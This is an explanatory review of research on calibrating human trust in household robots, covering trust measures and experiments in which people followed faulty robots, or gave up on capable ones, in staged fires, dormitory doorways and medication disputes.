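# Calibrating human trust in household robots

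## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's real ability. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a household robot to put a vase away on a shelf. If the robot often drops things and its owner leaves the room, it may drop the vase. If the robot hardly ever drops anything but the owner stands ready to catch the vase, or puts it away without the robot's help, the robot has saved no work. The owner's behavior alone doesn't show whether their trust is well calibrated, because leaving the room is sensible with a reliable robot but not with an unreliable one.

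Researchers studied this problem in workplaces long before it reached the home. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review in *Human Factors*, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. It also describes paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. Researchers call the crew's error misuse and the operators' error disuse. People can make the same errors with household robots, and they have no training or shift supervisor. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, and companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing home robots with arms and hands.

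### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's widely used definition describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent (here a robot) will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. By this definition, a person doesn't need trust to let a robot carry a cushion across an empty room, because there is no real uncertainty and nothing to lose.

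Reliance is behaviour, such as handing the robot a task, following its instructions or leaving it unwatched. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a man who has seen the robot carry twenty glasses without breaking one feels comfortable with it, decides to let it put a vase on the shelf, and leaves it to do so while he answers the door. But he might trust the robot and still shelve the vase himself because that is quicker than giving the instruction. Or, if his hands shake, he might give the vase to a robot he trusts little because he trusts himself less.

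Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. It is how much the robot deserves to be relied on for a given task under given conditions, so a robot may be trustworthy with plastic cups at noon but not with a vase at dusk. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the property that makes an agent a well-placed target for trust. Overtrust means trusting or relying on the robot more than its ability on the task warrants, and undertrust means doing so less than it warrants.

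People judge trustworthiness from partial evidence. Lee and See sort that evidence into performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its makers built it for). The owner of the vase might know that the robot has lifted bottles, that it tests its grip before it lifts, or that the manufacturer sells it for folding laundry. These facts can support different conclusions, and a good record with bottles is weaker evidence that the robot can handle the vase if its gripper is suited to cloth.

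Some sociologists think that "trust" is the wrong word for how people relate to robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument that trust between people is mutual, creates obligations, and can be betrayed by the trusted person for gain. On this view, a robot can disappoint its owner but cannot betray anyone, so people only rely on robots, as they rely on tools. The objection applies most strongly to studies that borrow their questions from research on trust between people. It doesn't remove the practical problem, because the owner still expects something of the robot and has to decide whether to leave it alone with a vase.

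### Trust calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches ability, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

Trust calibration concerns the level. If a robot shelves vases safely 90 times in 100 and the owner expects about 90, trust fits ability; an owner who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 50 undertrusts it. (Expected success is only a part of trust, but it is the part that one can set beside a success rate.) *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI systems, puts the comparison as a subtraction:

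Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust, M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and Δ = H − M. Trust counts as well calibrated while Δ lies between −τ and +τ. The person overtrusts the system when Δ is above +τ and undertrusts it when Δ is below −τ. The designer chooses the threshold τ, and riskier settings call for a smaller one because a ten-point error that is harmless with a plastic cup can cause harm with a pan of hot oil. M is hard to estimate because often nobody knows how trustworthy a robot is on an unfamiliar task.

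Confidence calibration is how closely a robot's stated chance of success matches how often it succeeds. A robot with good confidence calibration succeeds on about nine in ten of the tasks to which it gives a 90% chance. Unlike calibrated trust, this measure does not involve the person's trust in the robot.

Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the robot's ability changes. Suppose the rubber pads on the gripper wear smooth over a year, and safe lifts fall from 95 in 100 to 60. An owner who expected 78 in 100 all along has an average error near zero, since 78 is close to the midpoint. But because their trust never changed, the owner undertrusted the robot when the pads were new and overtrusts it now. A study that takes one reading, or averages many, will not detect this.

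Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust depends on the right task, mode and moment instead of applying to the robot as a whole. Lee and See distinguish functional from temporal specificity. An owner who lets the robot vacuum alone but watches its arm near glass shows high functional specificity. It is low if the owner assumes that a robot good at cleaning floors must also be good at handling shelves. An owner shows high temporal specificity if their trust drops in the evening, when the cameras work poorly, and recovers in the morning.

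### Robots that accept any request

A robot vacuum cleaner does one job, and its owner can learn how well it does it from a few weeks of use. Many newer household robots run on a robot foundation model, a large model trained on many tasks that turns camera images and a spoken or written request into robot movements. Sheidlower and colleagues name RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. Programmers don't write separate code for each kind of object. The model takes in the current image and the words "put the vase on the shelf", outputs a short movement for the robot's hand, then takes in a new image and repeats the process throughout the task. More varied training data and larger models tend to help such systems handle objects and requests that were not in the training data.

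Owners can ask for anything in ordinary language, and a robot starting to move is no evidence that it can finish the task. A home with 50 movable objects and 20 places to put them allows 1,000 requests of the form "put this there", even without counting changes in lighting or clutter. Developers test far fewer tasks, mostly short ones in which an arm picks something up and puts it down elsewhere. Sheidlower and colleagues collected 16 tasks from three published evaluations, including stacking cups, closing an oven door and moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. They point out that users will inevitably ask for tasks on which nobody has trained or tested the model.

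When developers test a task, they usually report its task success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Less often they report a failure case, a description of how the robot failed or may fail, such as gripping a vase by the rim and letting it slip. An owner who has both can decide whether to leave the robot unattended, stay close enough to catch the vase, or keep the robot away from it. For a new task the owner has neither, and must rely on tasks that look similar or on the robot's own estimate, whose accuracy only bench tests can establish. Low functional specificity is then hard to avoid, since the robot's record with bottles may be the only evidence of how it will handle vases.

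### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed thirty measures and found that researchers most often write their own questions, typically a single item on how much the participant trusts the system. The most popular published scale is a 12-item checklist from 2000, with items on reliability, integrity and deceptiveness. Later analyses found it less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers. Custom questions are also common in robot research. Of the human-robot papers reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used custom questions, 20.6% used validated instruments and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure.

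Questionnaires measure the attitude itself, which observers cannot see, and they fit into almost any study, but they seldom refer to what the robot can or cannot do. Participants in *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on robots that act on their own initiative, rated four statements such as "I can trust the robot system" from 1 to 7, and the average served as their general trust in robots. A person who would let the robot vacuum but never touch a vase has to combine both opinions in one number. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes more generally that much empirical work relies on such global ratings, although trust calibration is a relation between trust and ability. One scale made for robots is better suited to measuring calibration because respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will meet a given criterion, which researchers can compare with its success rate.

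Questionnaires are also hard to time. A long one interrupts the task if given partway through and relies on memory if given at the end. Either way, it will probably miss a ten-second dip in trust as the robot's arm wobbles. Some researchers therefore ask participants only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and repeat the question dozens of times.

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike agents, found 46 studies that relied on self-report alone and only 7 that drew on actual decisions or actions.

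| Measure | In the home | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The owner rates trust from 1 to 7 | The attitude, and changes in it between ratings | What the owner will do, or whether the rating fits the robot's ability |
| Compliance | The robot recommends the lower shelf and the owner uses it | Whether advice moves a decision, if the owner had another plan | Whether the owner agreed out of trust, haste or politeness |
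| Delegation | The owner hands over the vase though able to shelve it | Willingness to take a risk on this task | Trust in the robot apart from tiredness or low self-confidence |
| Intervention | The owner stops the arm | The moment when doubt outweighs the effort of stepping in | Milder doubt, or whether the robot would have succeeded |
| Monitoring | The owner looks over, or checks the shelf afterwards | Doubt that never leads to an intervention | Doubt apart from curiosity or boredom |

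Each kind of behaviour has causes other than trust. Kohn and colleagues report that busy people may leave a machine alone because they have no attention to spare, and that people rely on themselves when the risk is high. People with too little to do may check constantly. Checking also takes time and effort, so how often people check depends on that as well as on their doubt; some laboratories simulate this by adding a 30-second delay to each check. Two owners may both leave the kitchen, one because the robot seems excellent and the other because the baby is crying. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes the general point that the same yes-or-no decision to rely on a machine can come from high perceived trustworthiness in one person and low perceived trustworthiness in another.

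*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it is, on average, quite low, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers cannot detect overtrust from even a perfect record of what a person did unless they also know whether the robot was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with a calculation in which an AI system is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases. If they follow it whenever it is right and correct it whenever it is wrong, they decide correctly every time. If they follow all of its errors and overrule half of its good advice, they decide correctly in only 33.3% of cases, even though their acceptance rate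 is the same.

Two rates show the difference. The over-reliance rate is the number of wrong suggestions a person accepts, divided by all wrong suggestions. The under-reliance rate is the number of right suggestions the person declines, divided by all right suggestions. For example, a robot makes 100 suggestions about where and how to put things away, and 80 of them are right. The owner can accept or decline each one, and declining a wrong suggestion counts as a correct decision. Person A accepts everything. Person B accepts 60 of the 80 right suggestions and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Person C also accepts 65 suggestions but picks them at random, and so on average accepts 52 right ones and 13 wrong ones.

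| | Accepts | Decides correctly | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 100 of 100 | 80 | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% |
| Person B | 65 of 100 | 60 + 15 = 75 | 5/20 = 25% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Person C | 65 of 100 | 52 + 7 = 59 | 13/20 = 65% | 28/80 = 35% |

A decides correctly more often than B, but only B tells good advice from bad. B accepts 75% of the robot's right suggestions and 25% of its wrong ones, while A and C each accept right and wrong suggestions at the same rate. A's score of 80 is the robot's own score, so it would fall to 50 with a robot that was right half the time.

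Whether A or B does better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong suggestion is c times as bad as declining a right one, the total harm from errors is 20c for A and 5c + 20 for B. B does better when c exceeds 4/3. Breaking a vase is far more than 4/3 times as bad as spending a minute shelving it by hand.

Some study designs cannot measure both rates. If the robot never errs, the over-reliance rate has a denominator of zero, so the study cannot detect over-reliance, however trusting its participants are. The under-reliance rate is likewise undefined if the robot always fails. To measure both, researchers need a robot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they need to know which it was each time.

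A person can also accept a suggestion without relying on it. If B had already planned to put the vase on the lower shelf, the robot's advice to do so changed nothing. Suppose B's own plan matched the robot's on 50 of the 80 right suggestions. On the other 30, B switched to the robot's plan 10 times and kept the worse plan 20 times. B's under-reliance rate is then 20/30, or 67%, compared with 25% when all 80 suggestions are counted. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates both rates using only the cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's.

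*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice and found no agreed set of measures. Twenty of the experiments recorded the person's own decision before showing the advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which on its own would rank A above B. The experiments studied advice, mostly to lay people or crowd workers, rather than robots that handle objects. With such a robot, the closest equivalent of a first decision is the owner's forecast, made before the arm moves, of whether it will succeed. The owner then chooses whether to stay or leave. Recording the forecast also helps avoid judging reliance by luck. An owner who leaves the room while a robot with a 60% success rate handles a vase has taken a poor risk, even if the vase survives.

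### Disagreement over the goal

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for acceptance or calibrated trust. *RobotEQ 3.0* notes that people with higher trust are more likely to accept a robot that acts on its own initiative, so a company that wants its robots in daily use has a reason to increase trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust instead of only trying to increase it. In the worked example, persuading B to behave like A would raise B's correct decisions from 75 to 80, but it would also raise the number of errors B accepts from 5 to 20. A campaign for acceptance helps where undertrust is the problem, and nobody can know whether it is without measuring the robot's performance.

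Lee and See want trust to match ability, and Mazzola and colleagues pursue a similar aim they call "justified trust". This puts part of the burden on the user, who has to learn what the robot can do and keep up as it changes. Pagliarani and colleagues shift more of that burden to the designer, who has to make the robot as trustworthy as possible. If collision avoidance fails, a light arm with smooth surfaces and yielding joints does less damage, whether or not the person it hits has judged the robot correctly. They hold that a robot that needs continuous monitoring is not trustworthy, however safe and capable it is. But by safety they mean protection from injury, and soft joints protect the owner's fingers but not a vase. They also want people to form accurate expectations of the robot, so their approach still includes matching trust to ability.

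Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept trust calibration for well-defined problems but reject it as a general goal for decisions made with AI. Calibration presupposes that someone can tell whether the AI was correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the options are fixed. They write about advice, but the point also applies to household robots. A researcher can count how often a robot puts a vase on a shelf without breaking it. "Make the living room nice for my mother" has no such test, and the owner's idea of nice may change after seeing what the robot has done. A trust score also doesn't help an owner decide whether an heirloom should go on a high shelf at all. For requests like these, someone has to decide what counts as success before anyone can judge whether the owner's trust is too high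 or too low.

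## Experiments in which people followed faulty robots

Several teams have tested whether people would do what a robot asked when it had just made mistakes or when they had little reason to believe it. Many people did, but the robot's request was not always wrong, and people had reasons other than trust to comply.

### Odd requests in a friend's house

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's mistakes make people less willing to do as it asks. They brought 40 people aged 19 to 60, one at a time, to the Robot House, a realistic home setting at the University of Hertfordshire. Each participant played a guest who had come to make lunch with a friend. The friend was still out, so the guest dealt with the friend's robot. For one group, the robot carried out the guest's selections correctly and drove smoothly to its destination, while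 for the other it got a selection wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

The robot then made the same four requests of every guest. It asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to log in to the friend's account.

Guests who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice when asked. Accounts of the computer requests conflict. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues write that participants followed instructions that would have damaged property and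 breached privacy. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), summarising the same experiment in *Piggybacking Robots*, write that nobody carried out a task that breached digital privacy. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues ran the experiment, so their account probably deserves more weight.

With only 40 people, "about as willing" is imprecise. If each group had 20 people and two-thirds of each poured the juice, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 29 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 20 points.

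The kind of request did make a significant difference. Booth and colleagues' summary is that people were less likely to do things they could not undo. Guests could retrieve letters from a bin but not orange juice from a plant's soil, and 13 of the 40 did not pour the juice.

A small calculation shows how this finding could be connected to the gap between ratings and compliance. Suppose a guest complies whenever

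q × L < r

Here q is the guest's estimate of the chance that the request is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and r is the loss from refusing, such as an awkward moment. Let r be 1. If having to retrieve the letters is a loss of 2, the guest complies until q reaches 50%. If a ruined plant is a loss of 10, the guest complies only until q reaches 10%. If a few wrong turns by the robot raise q from 5% to 40%, the guest would rate the robot much lower and still throw away the letters, but would no longer pour juice on the plant.

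So people's ratings of a robot can fall a long way before they stop following it, and they should stop first when they can't undo an act. That reasoning predicts that fewer people would pour juice on the plant when the faulty robot asked, but Salem and colleagues report that the robot's performance had no substantial effect. Perhaps 40 people were too few to show one, or perhaps participants cared little about a plant whose owner existed only in the story.

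In that story, the robot's requests were bad, since few hosts want a visitor to throw away their unopened post. People who complied therefore relied on the robot more than they should have. It is less clear that they trusted it too much, because those who had seen it fail said they trusted it less.

### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, used smoke and a fire alarm to make the stakes seem higher. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher was driving it. The robot took half of the first 26 people directly to the room, but with the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

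Each volunteer then sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article while the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, marked with exit signs, was in another direction. All 26 volunteers followed the robot.

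The team then tried worse robots on 16 more people. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three variations: the robot was broken, was immobilised or gave incorrect guidance. In some of these trials the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. Ten people met the broken or immobilised robot, and nearly all of them still followed it in the fire. The exact number varies between the team's tallies. In WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that 37 of the 42 volunteers across all the trials followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) count one more person as having followed or stood by it.

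The remaining six people saw the robot point to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the way in. Robinette and colleagues stress that most of them did not leave by the way they had come. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. So four of the six did not get out on their own, but only two followed the robot's directions.

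"Overtrust" describes the dark room result better than the main result. The exit at the back of the building was real, so none of the first 26 people accepted a wrong suggestion. The 13 who had watched the robot circle had a reason to doubt it, but getting lost on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence that a robot will be wrong about fire exits. Gizmodo also points out that people may have thought the robot was sending them to the best exit, since the fire was near the other one.

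Wagner, Robinette and Howard, three of the experiment's authors, later doubted whether trust came into it at all. In their theory a situation calls for trust only if the person has a choice and values the possible outcomes in this order:

trusting a robot that comes through > not trusting it > trusting a robot that fails

People leaving the conference room may not have known they had a choice. Many did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third noticed the doorway they had come in through. The authors suggest that stress may narrow attention to the most obvious route, and they call the role of trust "open to debate".

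Even so, the robot clearly had a strong influence. Wagner's slides cite a finding by the US standards agency NIST that people tend to leave a burning building by the door they came in, and these volunteers went the other way. But none of the 42 evacuated without a robot present, so nobody knows how many would have found the marked exit on their own.

### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues studied people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On evenings in March 2016 they parked a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator drove it and chose its lines from a short script. As a resident approached, the robot said hello and asked to be let in. It needed someone to hold the door or press the wheelchair button. Signs at the entrances told residents not to let strangers follow them in. Less than a week before the study, students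 had also received an email about thieves who got in that way.

The team ran 72 trials with 108 people. In some, the robot stood inside and asked to be let out. In others, it said it was making a delivery and carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented.

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
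| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Cookie robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Groups were significantly more likely than individuals to help, and the cookies made a large difference to people on their own. Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to let the robot out as in. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 26 people, since 40% of those asked to let the robot out did so, compared with 19% of those asked to let it in.

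In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, in front of it or in the interview afterwards. People still helped the robot in 13 of those trials, including seven of eight individuals and six of seven groups. When nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped in 29 of 57 trials. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078), and the interviews may have exaggerated it. The team wrote questions asking helpers to describe their concerns or hesitations, and asking refusers why they kept the robot out. The first question is more likely to prompt talk of bombs. People also declined to be interviewed in 18 trials, so some who suspected a bomb and walked past may never have said so.

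The 13 trials are still hard to explain as trust. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, but they count every successful entry as overtrust. Someone who opens the door thinking the robot may be a bomb does not hold that belief. The researchers report that participants did not seem to be joking, and suggest that people assumed someone else, such as the guard on duty, would deal with the danger. One woman said she let the cookie robot in only so she could share the video on Snapchat.

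This robot had not failed at anything either. It was a stranger without an access card, and people's mistake, if they made one, was breaking the rule against letting strangers in. People break that rule for other people too. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory study had no human stranger for comparison, so it can't show whether people are laxer with robots. It does show that a box of cookies and a company name can earn a robot much of the trust that a good record would, which matters for any robot that asks to enter a home.

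### A disputed medicine time

Dangers at home are usually less obvious than a fire or a bomb. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that contradicts its user about when to take a medicine. They showed 176 online participants a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a Furhat, a talking robot with a human-like face. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the medicine, but the user remembers that the medicine is due at 5 p.m.

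The team made four versions of the video. In two, the robot was sociable, greeting the user, recalling earlier conversations and gesturing as it spoke. In one sociable version and one non-sociable version, it answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and system records. In the other two, it just stated the time. Participants then imagined themselves as the user and chose what to do. The robot's time was chosen by 113 participants and the remembered time by 53. One would have skipped the medicine, and nine gave another answer.

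Participants also named the most likely reason for the disagreement. The four commonest reasons went with very different choices.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made an error | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| The robot malfunctioned or had wrong or altered settings | 35 | 16 (46%) |
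| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

The explanation changed whom people blamed. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% blamed a third person, compared with 50% and about 5% without it. Neither the explanation nor sociability had a statistically significant effect on the choice.

With the explanation, 52 of 88 people chose the robot's time, compared with 61 of 88 without it, a fall of 10 percentage points. Among those who chose one time or the other, the data are compatible with anything from a 25-point fall to a 3-point rise. The shift in the causes people blamed would also have cut following by about 15 points, if people who named a given cause had followed the robot at the same rate with or without the explanation. Wang and colleagues may therefore have seen a real effect in a sample too small to confirm it.

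Wang and colleagues describe the preference for the robot's time as a tendency to overtrust, but the video never reveals whether that time was right. Memory and schedules can both be wrong, and a person who thinks they have misremembered acts sensibly in following the record. The 16 people who blamed the robot and followed it anyway come closer to overtrust, though this group includes people who thought that someone had updated the settings, perhaps correctly. The participants had no memory of their own to compare with the robot's time and no packet to check, and a wrong dose would not have harmed them. Wang and colleagues accept that people may respond differently to a robot in the room.

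The direction of that difference is uncertain, but a robot's physical presence has affected people's obedience before. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link.

### Ratings and actions

The gap that Salem and colleagues found between ratings and compliance recurs in other forms, partly because of when people give their ratings. After the staged fire, 81% of the people asked said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think these people inferred their trust from what they had done. All six people in the dark-room trials, including the two who went in, later said they would not trust the robot again. Both groups answered after the event, so their answers don't directly measure trust at the moment of choice.

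In the dormitory study, people who rated their trust in autonomous systems higher were more likely to have helped the robot. The correlation was 0.38, or about 15% of the variation in who helped. They also gave the rating afterwards, so helping the robot may have raised it. In the medicine study, people who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 7, and people who chose the time they remembered rated it at 4.25, but the difference was not significant.

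A warning label that lowers people's trust scores by a point may therefore leave them pouring the juice exactly as before.

### Obeying the experimenter

People in a laboratory tend to do as they are told, whether by a person or a robot, so their compliance may not show that they trust the robot. To examine this objection, Salem and colleagues sorted their participants' written explanations into overlapping categories. Twenty-six of the 40 people described following instructions without questioning them, as if on autopilot. Eight said that they had complied because it was an experiment, or that they would not normally act that way, and six expressed regret.

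Eight may be an undercount, since the researchers never asked participants directly whether the experiment was their reason. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. A few mentioned Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. If participants threw away the letters because they thought the university wanted them to, they were showing trust in the university.

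Salem and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. They reply that people also get into trouble outside the laboratory by following satellite navigation, a comparison Robinette also makes. They add that ethics boards would be unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger, and that participants would feel safe in an approved study anyway. Robinette's team had the same difficulty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the team considered whether volunteers might have felt no danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Several volunteers did dismiss the smoke as part of the experiment.

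Washburn and colleagues propose that signing up for a study makes people more likely to obey the robot, because people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, householders who had first answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to agree to let a team of men into their homes to list their household products.

To see how far volunteers would go, Washburn and colleagues recruited students in a university library to follow a remotely driven delivery robot and hand over packages. At one stop the robot waited outside a common room that might have been private. Nine of the eleven individuals with unlabelled packages left them on the floor outside, while three of the four with labelled packages went in. At another stop the robot waited for a minute in front of an emergency exit, and nobody opened it. This suggests that people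 who agree to take part in a study won't comply with everything. But the robot only beeped at the exit, and people were unsure what it wanted, so their failure to open the door is poor evidence of good judgment about robots.

The dormitory study is the best answer to the objection, because its participants met the robot before they met any researcher. But its robot had made no errors for them to ignore, so it doesn't answer the objection for the other studies. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem in the laboratory, using virtual reality. A robot shows participants round a university building and tells them they are free to go off on their own. In a second building it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman opens fire. It then gives bad advice, and finally tries to lead the person towards the shooter and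 away from exits that other characters are using to escape. In a comparison condition the robot announces that it is shutting down, which shows what people do without its advice. The experiment includes a wrong suggestion, a visible alternative and a control group, all of which the staged fire lacked, though everyone still knows that the gunman is virtual.

### Errors at the moment of decision

The timing of a robot's errors may explain some of the results better than a general willingness to obey. In the staged fire, mistakes the robot had made a few minutes earlier had no visible effect on whether people followed it. The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency led anyone not to follow.

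Something similar happened in the library when the delivery robot nudged the emergency exit instead of waiting in front of it. All three people who saw this concluded that the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it. The samples are tiny, with six people for the dark room and three for the door, but the results agree. In trust calibration terms, people's temporal specificity was poor, meaning that they reacted to a fault they could see but gave little weight to one they had seen before. If a home robot fumbled a cup in the morning, people might not watch it any more closely when it handled a vase in the afternoon.

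In simulated evacuations on a screen, however, many people stopped following a robot that had guided them badly in an earlier round.

### Hidden operators and brief encounters

Researchers steered the robots in the fire, dormitory and library experiments by remote control and scripted the one in the medicine video. In a Wizard of Oz study, a common method, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers produce the same fault on cue every time, but it also means that the robot has no ability of its own to compare with people's trust.

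Participants do not always believe that a robot is autonomous. Booth and colleagues asked participants about this and found no significant link between believing the robot was autonomous and helping it. But 61% of the people who suspected a remote operator spoke to the robot, compared with 33% of those who thought it was acting alone.

In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) had a small humanoid robot interact with 17 people, most of them over 60, in a laboratory furnished as a living room. The robot ran the whole interaction by itself, without a hidden operator. It told each person which of two coloured supplements to take, and in the error condition it named the wrong one and immediately corrected itself. The team studied people's trust in the robot and their intention to use robots at home, so the experiment provides more evidence about attitudes than about whether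 people take what a faulty robot recommends.

The robots in the older studies used scripted speech, so the results are limited evidence about robots that run on language models. The dormitory robot could say little more than "yes", "no" and its name, Gaia. When a member of one group asked whether it had a card for the door, it repeated its request, and the group let it in. A robot with a language model could have told a plausible story about a lost card. That might persuade more of the individuals who walked past the plain robot because they saw no purpose in it, or it might give suspicious people more to question.

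All these encounters were also short, and many participants had probably never met such a robot before. Some of Salem's participants said they were so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked. Booth and colleagues expect the novelty to wear off as robots become common. They also suspect that overtrust is fragile, because residents who had heard of one break-in by a robot would probably have been less obliging. Salem and colleagues raise the opposite case, in which a home robot works correctly for two years and then makes one serious mistake. Its owner would have much better reason to trust it than any of these participants had, and probably less reason to be watching it.

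## Experiments in which people turned down capable robots

People can also stop using a robot that would have served them well. This is harder to demonstrate than obedience to a faulty robot, because declining help is often sensible. In most experiments on the subject, the robot had failed, and some of the people who gave up on it were right to do so.

### Taking over from a self-driving robot

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people drive a real robot through a slalom course. Drivers could let the robot steer itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they steered with some safety protection from the robot. The team programmed the robot to take wrong turns for a period early, midway or late in the run. They also gave drivers other tasks, making the workload heavy enough that drivers would need the self-driving mode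 to finish in time.

After each wrong turn, drivers heard a spoken warning that gave the number of errors so far and the penalty. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues counted how often drivers changed mode and how many of those changes followed a warning.

| Bad spell | Changes of mode | Changes that followed a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 (9%) |
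| Middle | 181 | 17 (9%) |
| Late | 94 | 11 (12%) |

Drivers switched most when the bad spell came in the middle, perhaps because they were already used to relying on the robot and still had much of the course ahead. Nine in ten changes did not follow a warning.

The evidence on how fast drivers took over is mixed. Across all switches, drivers took twice as long to leave the self-driving mode when the bad spell came in the middle as when it came early. Among switches that followed a warning, drivers were slowest when the bad spell came early, but that comparison includes at most 39 switches.

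Yanco writes in *Designing Robots for Humans* that the drivers' pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and success at the other tasks. A driver who took over avoided the robot's wrong turns but had less attention for everything else. Kaniarasu and colleagues do not report how much this loss of attention hurt the drivers' results, so their counts do not establish whether drivers took over too soon or too late.

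Distrust did not always make people take over. Among drivers who switched after a warning, those who let more warnings pass before switching trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in self-driving mode (+0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people cannot tell its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. Desai and colleagues also found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

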